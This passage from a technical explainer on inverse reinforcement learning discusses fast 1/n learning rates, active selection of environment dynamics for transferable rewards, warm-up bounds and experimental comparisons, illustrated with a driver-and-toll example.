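The 2024 algorithm needs a number of demonstrations that grows as 1/ε̂², so the experts' shortfall under the learned reward falls only as 1/√n with n demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, improved this rate to 1/n for a single environment and rewards linear in d features.

Their learner knows the dynamics and solves a convex problem to find the reward weights that minimise the expert's observed shortfall, including the entropy bonus. The error in the average features of n demonstrations is of order 1/√n, and so is the resulting error in the weights. But the shortfall has its minimum at the true weights, so near them it grows with the square of the error, which is of order 1/n. Because of this quadratic growth, the theorem measures the error in the weights relative to the curvature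 of the shortfall. Errors in directions with little curvature hardly change behaviour, so they count for little in this measure.

In this measure, the squared error is at most on the order of

d* log(1/δ) / n

once n is large enough, plus a term that shrinks as 1/n². The effective dimension d* equals τd if the dynamics are deterministic and some reward in the class explains the expert exactly. For this case, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove a lower bound of order τd/n, so the rate is optimal up to logarithms. With random transitions d* can be larger, and they don't know whether an efficient algorithm can avoid the increase. The upper bound also holds if no reward in the class explains the expert, but the learner then approaches the best available weights instead of the true ones.

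Suppose we know everything about the driver except how much they dislike the toll. The curvature is p(1 − p)/τ, where p is the share of trips on the back road. With p = 27 per cent and τ = 0.1, it is about 2, and the average loss after n trips is about 0.05/n. If the driver preferred the motorway by 1 instead of 0.1, they would take the back road on one trip in 22,000. Estimating their dislike of the toll equally well would then take about 4,300 times as many trips, because a nearly deterministic expert gives little information about how strongly they prefer one route to the other. The loss would still fall as 1/n.

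Belomestny and colleagues do not assume that rewards are linear. Their method takes one record of N steps, estimates the expert's policy by maximum likelihood, and uses the formula above to find the rewards that explain that policy. It then picks the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's visits. The squared error in this reward is of order 1/N, multiplied by the complexity of the policy class and the mixing time of the process. If the class does not contain the expert's policy, there is a further error that does not shrink as N grows.

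If the class must approximate smooth functions of d continuous state variables, the rate for the squared error becomes N^(−2b/(2b+d)), up to logarithms, where b measures smoothness. With b = 2, halving the squared error takes 2.8 times as much data for two variables and 11 times as much for ten. A lower bound has the same dependence on N, but it assumes a shaping term fixed in advance, so it applies to a slightly different target.

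The chosen reward is unique, but it may not be the expert's. In a finite-horizon version of the delivery example, the same rule attributes 0.092 of the motorway's margin of 0.1 to the road and only 0.008 to punctuality, so an agent trained on this reward still prefers the motorway after the roadworks. The 2025 and 2026 rates describe how quickly a learner can find a reward for one environment, but not whether that reward will work in another.

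### Choosing the dynamics under which to watch the expert

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) combines the 1/n rate with several environments. The learner has a finite list of known dynamics, such as the settings of a driving simulator. In each of n rounds, it picks one and sees m demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert with a known temperature. Rewards are linear in known features, and the learner aims for a small loss under all the listed dynamics.

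The information that one set of dynamics gives about the reward weights is the curvature of the optimal value as a function of those weights. In the delivery example, the weights are u and w, and c is the motorway's advantage in punctuality. The curvature is p(1 − p)/τ times the square of the change in u + cw. On the original roads, c = 0.3, so raising w by 1 and lowering u by 0.3 leaves u + cw unchanged. The curvature in that direction is therefore zero, and no number of trips on those roads will reveal the change. During the roadworks, c = 0.1 and the curvature in the same direction is positive. Changes in reward at unreachable states also have zero curvature.

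The learner adds up the curvatures from all rounds so far. For each set of dynamics, it divides the curvature those dynamics would add in each direction by the curvature already accumulated in that direction. The largest of these ratios is the information gain. Suppose the learner has seen one trip on the original roads and one with c = 0.29. Another trip under either of these dynamics has a gain of 1, while a trip during the roadworks has a gain of about 740. After one trip during the roadworks, the gain from a second falls to just under 1.

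The gain also limits how much an agent trained on the current estimate can lose. This loss is at most about the gain of the target dynamics times the squared width of the learner's confidence region. The dynamics with the largest gain are therefore where the agent may do worst, and they are also the best ones to observe next.

### The warm-up and the transfer bound

The curvature depends on the true weights, which the learner doesn't know. The algorithm therefore first cycles through the whole list of dynamics until its estimate of the weights is good enough to calculate the gains to within a constant factor. After this warm-up, it always picks the dynamics with the largest estimated gain.

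Each active round raises the logarithm of the determinant of the accumulated information by at least about log(1 + gain). This logarithm can grow only as d_U log k over k rounds, where d_U is the number of independent directions that the listed dynamics can reveal together. On average, the gains must therefore shrink as d_U log k / k. More data never increase a gain, so the latest one is also at most of this order. If the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m is not too large, the loss under every set of dynamics on the list is at most

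Õ(d* d_U / (nm))

The bound for active choice does not depend on the number of listed dynamics. For a learner that cycles through the list, the same analysis gives a bound of d* times the length of the list, divided by nm. Active choice therefore has the better guarantee only when the list has more than d_U entries. Increasing m, the number of demonstrations per round, stops improving the bound once m reaches the order of d*H²/τ.

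The length of the list does affect the warm-up. The bound on its length is

number of dynamics × (2R²β² / λ), with the fraction rounded up

where β is the width of the confidence region at the end of the budget, R grows as H²/τ, and λ is the information in the least-known direction after one pass through the list. If only a few of the dynamics are informative, adding uninformative ones lengthens the warm-up in proportion. If all are equally informative, λ grows too and offsets most of the increase, but the learner still has to try each one at least once.

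The warm-up bound is also very cautious. For the driver, with the original roads and the roadworks as the only two settings, one trip per round and δ = 0.05, it is about 75 million trips, but a thousand trips in each setting were enough for a typical error of 0.05 in w. The bound depends on the unknown weights, so a user can't calculate it in practice, though a looser version avoids this problem.

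For target dynamics outside the list, the guarantee has an additional bias term, proportional to the target's curvature in directions that no listed dynamics reveal, multiplied by the square of the largest allowed weights. Reducing this bias requires a different list, because more demonstrations or a better order of observation would not change it.

Unlike the 2024 theorem, this guarantee doesn't require every policy to visit every state. The paper also cites a 2026 result by Hao and colleagues for one source and one given target. That result requires source data that cover the states visited in the target, much like the coefficients of Zhao and colleagues.

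### What active choice saved in experiments

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compared the algorithm with round-robin observation, several earlier methods and a version of the algorithm without the warm-up. Nobody can calculate the required length of the warm-up, so the experiments set it to a third of the budget. In random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, each method could use ten sets of dynamics and 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs. In the "uniform" lists, all pairs of dynamics differed by a similar amount, while in the "mixed" lists some dynamics were similar and others isolated.

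| Method | Uniform list | Mixed list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With uniform lists, the main benefit came from watching the expert under several dynamics, and the order hardly mattered. With mixed lists, round-robin did little better than behavioural cloning, while active choice reduced the loss by about a third. The algorithm mostly chose dynamics that were isolated or that resembled many others. When all the dynamics on a list revealed the same information, no method had a clear advantage.

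The largest reduction in demonstrations came in a maze task with 49 states and 100 random mazes. Active choice without a warm-up matched with 20 demonstrations what round-robin achieved with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60. The theorems do not cover the variant without a warm-up, which achieved the fivefold reduction. The researchers suggest that active choice may find the unexplored directions by itself, but they have no proof.

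The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In an open maze of this kind, the entropy-regularised expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares have the same reward. When indifferent, an exactly optimal expert could wander the same way or stand still, so its behaviour would be harder to interpret.

### Why 1/n and 1/√n are not rival rates

With a generative model, the number of queries grows as 1/ε², so the error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples from an unknown environment. The 1/n rates in the 2026 papers are not directly comparable, because there n is the number of expert demonstrations. These papers also assume that the learner already knows the dynamics or can solve for optimal policies in them. If it has to learn the dynamics first, it needs additional samples. Belomestny and colleagues construct an estimator for unknown dynamics,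 but it adds further error terms and works in only one environment.

The 2026 bounds also cover a smaller set of possible rewards. They use d known features and rely on the expert's randomness to measure margins. The bounds for the feasible set have to cover every reward that explains an optimal expert, where a reward can take a separate value for each state and action.

Loss is also measured differently. Suppose the driver takes the back road on 27 per cent of trips and an agent takes it on 28 per cent. The agent earns 0.001 less plain reward per trip than the driver, but only about 0.000025 less when we include the entropy bonus, because the driver's policy maximises reward plus bonus. If the deviation shrinks tenfold, the loss in plain reward also shrinks tenfold, while the loss with the bonus shrinks a hundredfold. A loss of order 1/n with the bonus can therefore still mean a loss of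 order 1/√n in plain reward.

Assuming the wrong temperature does little harm if the true temperature is the same in every environment. Doubling both the reward and the temperature leaves the expert's behaviour unchanged, so a learner that assumes twice the true temperature recovers twice the true reward. But if the temperature changes with the dynamics, assuming a constant one can distort the inferred reward. If the driver chose more randomly during the roadworks, with a temperature of 0.2, a learner that assumed 0.1 throughout would infer u = −0.125 and w = 0.75. It would predict that the driver prefers the motorway whenever the advantage in punctuality exceeds 0.17, when the true threshold is 0.2. The 2026 theorems on active choice allow for such mistakes, but add an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert appears under the assumed model.
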